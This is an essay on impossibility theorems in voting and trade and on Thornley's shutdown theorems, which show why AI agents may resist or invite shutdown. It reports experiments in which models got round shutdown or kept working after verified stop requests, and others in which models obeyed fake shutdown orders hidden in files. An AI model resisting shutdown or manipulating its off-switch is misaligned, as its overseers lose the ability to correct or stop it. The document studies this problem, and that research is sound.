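# How social choice and mechanism design got past impossibility theorems, and what carries over to AI shutdown incentives

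## Impossibility theorems and what it means to escape one

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem, is a proof that a list of conditions cannot all hold together. Each condition usually looks modest on its own, which is why the results surprise people. In the most famous example, published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining people's rankings into one collective ranking can meet a handful of requirements that most people would want of a fair method. His result set the agenda for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Theorems of the same form followed in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules, such as those for auctions or elections, that work well even when participants may lie to gain.

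Work continued in both fields, and economists and philosophers found ways past many of these theorems, though each required giving something up. Their experience is now useful for AI too, because several theorems show that an artificial agent meeting a few ordinary-looking conditions will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. The old and new theorems are all about preferences and share a vocabulary.

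### Preferences

Suppose Ines has two job offers, one as an orchestral violist and one as a land surveyor. Theorists use a single relation, "at least as good as", to describe how she compares them. If the orchestra is at least as good to her as surveying, but not the other way round, she prefers the orchestra. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. It is also logically possible that neither is at least as good as the other. She then has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that is not indifference. Completeness rules out such gaps by requiring that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

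Indifference and a gap look alike from outside, since in both cases Ines prefers neither job. A small change to one offer can distinguish them. Suppose the orchestra adds 100 euros a year to its salary. Ines prefers the better-paid viola job to the original one, so if she was indifferent between the original and surveying, she must now prefer the orchestra to surveying. If she still prefers neither, she has a gap.

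Completeness is a demanding assumption about real people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. Some gaps in a person's preferences close once she thinks harder or learns more, but others may never close. For example, she may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda.

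The raise decides the choice only if preferences are also transitive, meaning that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay 10 cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that it is always worth paying something for a preferred option, whatever trades came before, and not everyone accepts that.

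Transitivity is hardest to defend for indifference. For example, a drinker might face a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. If the drinker cannot taste a single grain, they are indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. A weaker condition avoids this problem by requiring only strict preference to be transitive.

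An agent's options seldom have certain outcomes, either. If Ines turns the surveyors down while the orchestra is still holding auditions, she may be choosing a 70 per cent chance of the viola job and a 30 per cent chance of no job. A set of outcomes with a probability for each is called a lottery. Most of decision theory concerns preferences between lotteries, and so do the shutdown theorems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's first shutdown theorem with six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices, including transitivity.

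### The majority cycle and Arrow's theorem

Three voters rank three options:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

The voters settle each pair by majority. Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, so A beats B by two to one. Voters 1 and 2 put B above C, so B beats C. Transitivity would then require A to beat C, but voters 2 and 3 put C above A, so C beats A. The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, just as the stamp collector does, even though every voter has a complete and transitive ranking.

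Because of the cycle, a chair who sets the order of votes can choose the winner. Suppose the chair holds one vote between two options and then pits the winner against the remaining option. If the first vote is A against B, C wins in the end. If it is B against C, A wins, and if it is A against C, B wins.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and for a century and a half people who worried about it compared voting methods one at a time. Arrow came at it from the other side. He wrote down properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. In the form that is now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five conditions on a social choice rule, meaning a rule that turns many people's rankings into one:

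- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. With three voters, three options and ties allowed, there are 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group shares whatever everybody else thinks.
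- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

If the three voters above change their rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA, the position of B changes, but each voter still ranks A against C as before. Independence therefore requires the rule to rank A against C as before too. In effect, the rule has to settle each pair separately, and nothing guarantees that the results will fit together into a ranking.

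Majority voting meets every condition on the list except social ordering, which it fails because it can produce a cycle. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that any rule meeting the other four conditions yields a cycle for some combination of individual rankings. Condorcet's example with three voters is the smallest case of this. For some combination of rankings, the cycle includes every option, so the group has no best option and no worst one.

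### When people misreport

A group often needs to choose one winner rather than rank every option. As Demuynck (2026) explains in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, the theorem applies to such choices. It also accounts for the possibility, which Arrow left aside, that voters may not report what they really think.

Suppose five voters each vote for one option. The option with the most votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Two voters choose A and two choose B. The fifth likes C best, then B, then A. If she votes honestly, A and B tie and A, her least favourite, wins. If she votes for B instead, B wins by three votes to two, so she gains by lying. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by lying, whatever the voters' preferences.

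The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that almost no voting rule is strategy-proof. Their theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner, allow at least three options to win, and let voters have any preferences. Any such rule that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) limited the claim to systems "in which chance plays no role", a qualification that turned out to matter. The result is closely related to Arrow's, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proofs of it link opportunities for strategic voting to failures of independence.

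Voting rules usually involve no money. One could suspect that payments would help, since a payment can reward honesty. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, tested the idea on the simplest market there is. One person owns an object, another may want it, and each knows privately what the object is worth to them. A mechanism takes their two reports and fixes whether the object changes hands and how much the buyer pays. Myerson and Satterthwaite asked for three guarantees:

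- Incentive compatibility: each trader does best on average by reporting honestly, provided the other does so too. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, under which honesty is best whatever the other person reports.
- Individual rationality: neither trader, knowing their own valuation, expects to lose by taking part.
- Efficiency: the buyer gets the object whenever she values it more than the seller does, and never when she values it less.

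If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value within each range has positive probability density, then no mechanism delivers all three without money from outside. A buyer who would pay 90 does better to claim 60 if the trade still happens, and the seller likewise gains by overstating their own valuation. Giving both traders enough to make honesty worthwhile takes more money than the trade creates.

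### What a theorem leaves open

Each of the three results shows that a set of conditions C₁ to Cₙ cannot all hold together, so any existing rule must violate at least one of them. Every electoral system in use therefore violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting violates social ordering, and the Borda count, which gives options points according to their place in each voter's ranking, violates independence.

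Escaping an impossibility theorem means choosing which of its conditions to break. Economists call it a relaxation when they drop or weaken one condition so that the rest can hold. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies social choice theory to ranking machine-learning models on many tests at once, treats escape the same way and adds that the violation should be plausible. Similarly, *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a proof that certain physical assumptions conflict with a theory's predictions, so physicists must abandon at least one assumption.

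The proof of an impossibility theorem does not settle which of its conditions to give up. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, argues that scientists have often missed this point, and that whole research programmes stopped as a result. His main case comes from particle physics. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with those that relate different particles to one another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated conditions, that only a trivial combination was possible, in which the two kinds of symmetry stay independent. Work on the problem largely ended. Within a few years three separate groups had found a non-trivial combination, now called supersymmetry. None of them was trying to get round the theorem, and none cited it in their first papers.

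The three groups did not change any of the five stated conditions. Coleman and Mandula had also assumed, without listing it, that symmetries are represented by a particular kind of algebra, and the groups happened to use a more general one. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems", because each shows which assumptions someone might try changing, including mathematical ones that nobody thought to state.

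The lesson from physics also applies to voting and trade. Dardashti contrasts physics with pure mathematics, where people seldom dispute what a theorem implies. Arrow's theorem is pure mathematics as a piece of reasoning, but as a claim about elections it depends on how Arrow chose to represent preferences and rules, and that choice is as open to revision as the physicists' algebra. Arrow also regarded his conditions as value judgments, not self-evident truths. The one difference is that a physicist can hope an experiment will help her choose which assumption to drop, while the designer of a voting rule has to decide which condition she can best do without.

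Unlisted assumptions are easy to find in economics. Arrow built social ordering into his definition of a rule instead of stating it as a condition, and later writers separated it out to see what happens without it. He also assumed that voters submit only rankings, which rules out grades or scores. The bargaining theorem similarly assumes in its set-up, though not in the statement of the impossibility itself, that utility is quasi-linear, which roughly means that an extra euro is worth the same to a trader whether or not she ends up with the object. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, relax this assumption and find that efficient trade becomes possible provided the traders' utility does not respond too strongly to their private information.

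### Three tests for a relaxation

Dropping a theorem's condition on paper is easy. Whether doing so amounts to an escape depends on three questions. Can anyone drop the condition in practice? Does dropping it block the proof, or does a closely related theorem still apply? What is lost by dropping it?

Whether an impossibility theorem can be escaped in practice depends on the situation. A committee can give up independence by adopting the Borda count, but it can't choose what its members prefer. A rule that works only for some combinations of preferences is therefore an escape only where the other combinations never arise. Arrow accepted that this can happen. If each person cares only about their own consumption, a rule need not cater for people who would rather have less. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) makes a related point about quantum physics,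 arguing that some no-go theorems that constrain any theory of how nature might work lose their force when the question becomes which devices people can build to imitate quantum statistics.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example of an escape that is nearly useless. Suppose the seller values the object at either 1 or 4, and the buyer at either 0 or 3, with even odds in each case. The rule "sell at price 2 if both are willing" then meets all three guarantees. Trade happens exactly when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, both gain, and neither can do better by lying. This works because values between the extremes have zero probability. The impossibility returns if even a tiny probability is spread over the whole of both ranges, so few real sellers could be sure enough of their buyers to rely on this escape.

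Escaping one impossibility theorem can still leave a related one in force, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's account of the trading problem shows. William Vickrey had shown that no mechanism can make honesty the best policy whatever others do, reach an efficient outcome, and operate without outside money. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet avoided this result by requiring only that honesty be best on average when others are honest. However, their mechanisms could leave some participants expecting to lose by joining in. Myerson and Satterthwaite added the requirement that nobody should expect to lose, and found another impossibility even under the weaker honesty condition.

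Something similar happened with the weaker form of transitivity. In 1969 Amartya Sen let the group's indifference be intransitive, as in the coffee example, while keeping its strict preferences transitive, and he produced a rule that met this weaker demand and all of Arrow's other conditions. He needed an actual rule to show that the weaker demand avoids Arrow's result, because removing a premise from a proof shows only that the conclusion no longer follows from the remaining premises. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason. But Gibbard then showed that every rule of this kind is an oligarchy, of which a dictatorship is the one-member case. In an oligarchy, the shared strict preferences of some group of people always prevail, and each member of that group can stop the collective from strictly preferring one option to another when he or she strictly prefers the reverse.

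If all three voters from the majority cycle are oligarchs, they disagree about every pair of options, so someone vetoes ranking either option above the other. The group ends up indifferent between A, B and C, which removes the cycle but leaves no guidance about what to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this route past Arrow as unpromising, and that seems right for a body that has to reach decisions.

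Sometimes economists can put a number on the price. Suppose the buyer's and the seller's valuations are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that an outsider who wants to restore all three guarantees must put in a subsidy of at least

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The outsider has to contribute as much as the trade is worth. The buyer values the object more than the seller only half the time, and then by a third on average, so efficient trade creates an average gain of one sixth per meeting. Without the outsider's contribution, some worthwhile trades fail.

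A subsidy and a veto are different kinds of loss, and people with different purposes will rank them differently. A treaty organisation whose members would rather leave than be outvoted may see the veto as the main attraction of an oligarchy, while a town council with a deadline for passing its budget will not. Dardashti notes the same of physicists, who draw different conclusions from a single theorem because they wanted different things from the theory it constrains.

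## What the shutdown theorems assume and prove

An AI agent can usually get more of its task done if it keeps running, so most tasks give it some reason to avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For simple systems this does not matter. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, does not know that people could turn it off and could not stop them if it did. An agent that browses the web, runs code and writes to people may have both the knowledge and the means. It could copy itself to another server, for example, or persuade its operators to leave it on. (Words like "know" and "want" are shorthand in this literature. An agent wants something if it acts as though it did.)

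In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned this worry into a design problem. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would make the agent shut down when its programmers pressed the button, but give it no reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to pursue its normal goal the rest of the time, and any new agents it built to obey the button.

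Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, leaves out the requirement about new agents. In his version, the agent should:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Soares and colleagues forbid an agent from causing its own shutdown because an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed but cannot reach it might do something harmful so that its programmers press it. The last requirement rules out the trivial solution of an agent that does nothing. Even if safe but useless agents were easy to make, developers might still choose to build useful ones that resist shutdown.

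### A payoff for shutting down

Programmers could reward the agent for shutting down when they press the button, but Soares and colleagues showed why it is hard to get the size of the reward right. In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. If they haven't, the agent is scored on its normal task. If they have, and it shuts down, it gets a fixed payoff *c*.

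Suppose the normal task is worth 10, the shutdown button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed, and the agent gets a payoff of *c* if it is pressed. The agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent by misleading the programmers, but this reduces the value of its task to 9. Leaving them alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, and misleading them has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so misleading them is better whenever *c* is below 7.75. If the agent can also raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, with the same loss of task value, doing so is better than leaving them alone whenever *c* is above 10.25. Leaving the programmers alone is therefore the agent's best option only when *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25.

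The safe range also depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulation. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and if the agent loses nothing, only a payoff of exactly 10 is safe. Soares and colleagues proved in general that for any utility-losing action that makes a press less likely, some payoff is low enough to make the agent take it, and for any that makes a press more likely, some payoff is high enough.

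The right payoff therefore equals whatever the agent expects to gain by carrying on, which keeps changing. An agent that is at first indifferent to its button being pressed has a good reason to stay on if it then wins the lottery. Soares and colleagues examined a repair called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the payoff so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button, but this created new problems.

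Their theorems apply only to agents that maximise the expected value of a utility function. Other theorems concern most of the reward functions an agent might have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) traces the conclusion of these other theorems to the fact that an agent cannot leave the shutdown state and so loses every later option. Thornley instead starts from conditions on preferences, as Arrow did, so his results cover a wider class of agents and show which assumptions someone might try to drop.

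### The First Theorem: from preferences to manipulation

In Thornley's framework, the agent takes an action at each time step, and that action and the environment's current state determine how likely each next state is. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions until the agent shuts down. Each action gives the agent a lottery over trajectories, with probabilities given by the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Thornley also assumes that the agent never takes an action if it prefers another available action.

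The First Theorem concerns a situation with three possible actions, which differ in how likely they make a press:

| Action | What the agent does | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | tries to stop anyone pressing the button | *f* (lowest) |
| Leave | leaves the button alone | *g* |
| Cause | tries to get the button pressed | *h* (highest) |

Whichever action the agent takes, it faces the same lottery *U* if the button is unpressed and the same lottery *P* if it is pressed.

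The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may still care a great deal about whether the button ends up pressed.
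- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two things, it does not mind if probability moves from one to the other. For example, if it is indifferent between *X* and *Y*, it is indifferent between 0.1*X* + 0.4*Y* + 0.5*Z* and 0.3*X* + 0.2*Y* + 0.5*Z*.
- Transitivity: the condition that the stamp collector's preferences violated.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X*, with *Y* as the alternative, to a lower one.

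An agent that meets all six conditions will always choose Prevent if it prefers *U* to *P*, and Cause if it prefers *P* to *U*.

In the first case, the proof has to cover three versions of *U* and three of *P*, because a trajectory includes a record of the action that led to it. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the agent indifferent between any trajectory that follows Prevent and the matching one that follows Leave or Cause. The fourth condition extends this indifference from single trajectories to lotteries, so the agent is indifferent among the three versions of *U* and among the three versions of *P*. By transitivity, if the agent prefers one version of *U* to the matching version of *P*, it has the same preference after every action.

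That leaves only the probabilities. Writing *X* ≻ *Y* for "the agent prefers *X* to *Y*", Better Chances gives

$$fP + (1-f)U \;\succ\; gP + (1-g)U \;\succ\; hP + (1-h)U,$$

because *f* is smaller than *g* and *g* is smaller than *h*. By Backward Induction, these three lotteries are what the agent takes Prevent, Leave and Cause to offer. If the chances of a press are 5, 50 and 95 per cent, for instance, the agent sees a choice between a 95, a 50 and a 5 per cent chance of the outcome it likes better. It picks Prevent. Option Set Independence is in the background throughout, since without it one could not speak of "the" preference between *U* and *P* without listing everything else on offer.

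The result becomes an impossibility theorem like those in social choice if one adds a requirement that the agent leave its button alone. The six conditions, a preference about the button, and that requirement cannot all hold together. An agent with no preference between *U* and *P* would avoid this conflict, because it would also have no preference among the three actions. Perhaps, then, developers could build agents that don't care whether anyone presses the button.

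### The Second Theorem: why useful agents tend to care

Thornley's Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can only rarely lack such a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps.

If such an agent lacks a preference between *X* and *Y*, then it prefers any option better than *X* to *Y*, and it prefers *Y* to any option worse than *X*. The same holds with *X* and *Y* swapped. Because the agent's preferences have no gaps, it must be indifferent between *X* and *Y*, and the rest follows from Transitivity. The same reasoning applied to Ines's job offers, where a raise of 100 euros was enough to break a tie.

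Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory is short if someone shuts it down early and long otherwise, and in either case it may discover anything from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least when comparing trajectories of the same length. The six short trajectories and six long ones form 36 pairs of one short and one long.

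The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs, so it has one in at least 30. Suppose it is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one. It prefers 4 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a long one, so it must also prefer them to 3 in a short one. Likewise, it must prefer 3 facts in a short trajectory to 2 in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short trajectory and at most one long one.

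An agent that cares only about its total number of facts reaches the maximum of six ties. If it expects 4 facts from a long trajectory and 3 from a short one, it wants to stay on, and by the First Theorem it will choose Prevent. If it expects 3 from a short trajectory and 2 from a long one, it will choose Cause. An agent that makes finer distinctions has ties in a smaller share of pairs. With 100 possible totals instead of six, it can be indifferent in at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs.

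These figures count pairs of trajectories, so they don't measure how often an agent will try to manipulate its button in practice, which depends on the situations it meets. Real agents also won't have such neat preferences. But the argument requires only that an agent have many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and it is hard to see how an agent without them could do a job well.

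### The Third Theorem: what an agent will pay

The First Theorem assumes that manipulating the button uses none of the agent's resources. In practice it takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its task. Thornley's Third Theorem shows why this can't be relied on to deter a patient agent.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent's achievements are listed step by step, so that ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ means it finds 50 facts at the first step and none at the second, and shuts down at the third. A reasonably patient agent should prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first:

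$$\langle 0, 101, \text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle 50, 0, \text{shutdown}\rangle.$$

Suppose it also makes no difference to the agent whether it shuts down straight after finding its 50 facts or spends one more step finding nothing. It is then indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity,

$$\langle 0, 101, \text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle 50, \text{shutdown}\rangle.$$

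The agent would give up 50 facts now to avoid shutdown at the second step and find 101 facts instead. It could use all the resources it would have put into finding those 50 facts to keep the button unpressed.

The general theorem does not need the assumption about the empty step. Thornley lets a number stand for how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. Besides Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, he assumes Pareto Indifference: if two trajectories match in these numbers at every step, and in when the button is pressed, the agent is indifferent between them. He then considers an agent that is patient in the following sense. It would give up an amount *e* at an earlier step to gain *ke* at a later one, but it would not accept an extra *e* earlier if that meant losing *le* later. Leaving out any other steps, its preferences are

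$$\langle i-e,\; j+ke\rangle \;\succ\; \langle i,\; j\rangle \;\succ\; \langle i+e,\; j-le\rangle.$$

In ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩, the agent shuts down before the later step. By Completeness, it either prefers the middle trajectory to this one, prefers this one, or is indifferent. If it prefers the middle trajectory, Transitivity implies that it also prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to shutdown, so it would sacrifice *e* to stay on. If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers shutdown to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩, so it would pass up an extra *e* to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both conclusions hold.

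Indifference to the button therefore gives no protection here. An agent that was exactly indifferent between carrying on and shutting down would still give something up to influence which one happened whenever a better future was available.

More patient agents will give up more to influence whether they are shut down. If the fact-discovering agent did not discount the future at all, it would give up 100 facts now to stay on and find 101 later. Thornley suggests that developers could train impatient agents by giving them less reward for later achievements. But an agent that cares little about the future is also bad at any task that takes planning. The approach would work only if overseers could ensure that manipulation actually required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

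The Third Theorem is about which trajectories an agent prefers, and it does not show that any available action will offer the trade. An agent may be willing to give up 50 facts to keep its button unpressed but have no way to do so. This is less reassuring for more capable agents, which are more likely to have a way.

### Which condition to drop

Thornley argues that we can be sure an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button only if we are sure it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether doing so would help keep the agent shutdownable. In 2024, he found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes. The table matches the conditions to the strategies that give them up.

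| Condition | Theorems that use it | Escape strategy that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | First, Second, Third | Compensate the agent for shutdown by an amount that depends on what else it could get |
| Completeness | Second, Third | Give the agent preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, and let it choose at random between them |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Penalise manipulation, or give obedience strict priority over the task |
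| Patience | Third | Settle for a short-sighted agent |
| Transitivity | First, Second, Third | None that clearly helps |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | None that clearly helps |
| Better Chances | First | None, as sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it |
| Backward Induction | First | None, as an agent that cannot think one step ahead is of little use |
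| Pareto Indifference | Third | None that Thornley singles out |

Thornley has since worked mostly on the Completeness assumption. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, apply a training method for this to language models and simpler agents.

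Some strategies leave every condition in place. Overseers could keep an agent out of situations where it can affect its button, give it reason to treat a press as information about how well it is doing, or accept a small risk of manipulation. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) goes furthest in this direction. It embraces the conclusion that agents will have preferences about their buttons and suggests that developers could build agents that want to be shut down, so that a dangerous one with access to its off-button "will simply push it and be done".

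### What happens when someone asks

Thorstad accepts the proof of the First Theorem but doubts that it describes the cases people worry about. He gives the example of his dog, which picks something up on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it than not, but given that its owner has asked it to drop it, the dog would rather do so. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem concerns only the first kind of preference, since nobody in Thornley's set-up has asked the agent to shut down.

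Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request can change the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent carries on. An agent that wants to avoid disasters may then come to prefer *P* to *U*. All six conditions can still hold, but they now lead the agent towards shutdown.

Under the First Theorem, such an agent would choose Cause. Thornley counts this as a failure, but Thorstad does not. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown from his own statement of the problem because he sees nothing clearly wrong with an agent inviting shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

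An agent may also care about doing what people ask, apart from what results. Such an agent is not indifferent between two trajectories that begin with the same request and differ only in whether it then resists, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and the proof no longer applies.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, derive a version of Thornley's result by another route, assuming that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. The agent's utility is then a sum of two parts, one for the task and one for shutdown. If the shutdown part favours staying on, it does so even after someone has told the agent to stop, and if it favours stopping, it does so even when nobody has asked. Letting the value of shutdown depend on the instruction avoids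 this problem. Benavoli and colleagues call this a simple idea but warn that it is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

Thornley's 2024 paper gives a reason to doubt that training can supply this kind of respect. Suppose developers put an agent where it can block someone's way to the button, and give it less reward whenever it does. After enough practice, it always lets the person through. It may have learned to leave the button under human control, or only to stay out of the way. A powerful agent could also hide behaviour that people would dislike, make threats, set up a decoy button, or get another agent to do the blocking. Developers can train against each of these, but Thornley points out that the agent could still learn only a list of specific aversions, and no general aversion to button manipulation, because "button manipulation" has no simple definition for it to learn.

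Even a fully general aversion might be too weak. An agent could resist every temptation in training and then encounter a much stronger one after deployment. Nobody can yet measure the strength of an AI system's aversions by inspecting it. The Third Theorem adds to the concern, because a patient agent may be willing to sacrifice a lot to find a method of manipulation that its developers never thought of.

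Thorstad replies that this gets the burden of proof wrong. He argues that developers would need to train in a special aversion to button manipulation only if their agents were otherwise inclined to ignore urgent requests and cause disasters, which Thornley has not shown. An agent may often fail to do what people want without being so indifferent to them that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

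Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem supports the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, and he is right that it cannot without further assumptions about what agents care about. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will not interfere with its shutdown button. An agent that honours 99 of every 100 shutdown requests fits Thorstad's view well but does not provide that assurance.

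Researchers can test how far today's systems respect requests. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that confusion about the instructions caused much of it. But Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though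 models are supposed to give priority to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

Newer models do better but still sometimes fail to comply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model on a single set, at 11.7 per cent. In the developer sessions, about three-fifths of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

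Some of the failures look like the behaviour the theorems describe. In 12 to 26 per cent of failures, depending on the set, the model's stated reason was that the task mattered more than stopping. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly gone, it replied that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Many other failures have a more innocent explanation. On the set with the most failures, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious. A model's stated reason may not be its real one. The tests also measured how models respond to a request to stop, which is easier to observe than whether an agent would tamper with a shutdown button in advance.

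Suspicion is also sometimes justified, because a shutdown request can be fake. To respect requests in Thorstad's sense, an agent has to know who made them. In separate runs where the models had no way to check requests, Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. Qwen obeyed none, but without the check it also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on one set of tasks.

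These results support Thorstad to the extent that a clear request usually changes what a model does. They also show that no one can assume an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, let alone that it will do so strongly enough in every situation that matters.

### Given preferences and designed ones

In social choice, the designer takes people's preferences as given and chooses the rule. In the shutdown problem, the designer tries to choose the preferences that the agent will act on. Thornley calls this kind of work constructive decision theory, to distinguish it from the study of how agents actually behave and how rational agents would behave.

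This changes what we lose by dropping a condition. Most people want a voting method to satisfy Arrow's conditions, so giving up any of them is a loss in itself. Hardly anyone wants an AI agent to have complete preferences for their own sake, so nothing would be lost if an agent with preferential gaps did its job just as well and did not interfere with its shutdown button. Electoral reformers don't have this option, because they cannot fix a majority cycle by asking voters to have different preferences.

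But developers have less control over an agent's preferences than a committee has over its voting rule. A committee can adopt the Borda count by voting for it, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Developers who want an agent with preferential gaps must train it to have them through an automated process of trial and error, and they cannot look inside the agent afterwards to confirm that the training worked. Thornley therefore expects a solution to need three parts: conditions on preferences, a proof that an agent meeting them is shutdownable, and a way of training agents to meet them. Arrow's successors needed only conditions and a proof, because a rule does not have to be trained.

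Mechanism design is a closer comparison, because its designers also cannot see what participants want, and participants may gain by lying about it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent whose goals differ from those its programmers intended has a similar reason to mislead them, since they might change its goals if they found out. Developers may therefore have to judge whether training has worked from the behaviour of an agent that benefits from appearing to have the intended goals.

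## Restricting the cases a theorem must cover

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that give a result for every possible combination of rankings. Some groups don't need such a rule, because their members' rankings always follow a pattern.

### Voters on a line

The economist Duncan Black described the best-known pattern of this kind in 1948. Suppose three housemates are deciding how many hours a day to run the heating. Ada wants 2 hours, Bruno 5 and Chloe 9, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from their ideal. Their preferences are single-peaked, which means that a graph of how much each person likes the options rises to one peak and then falls.

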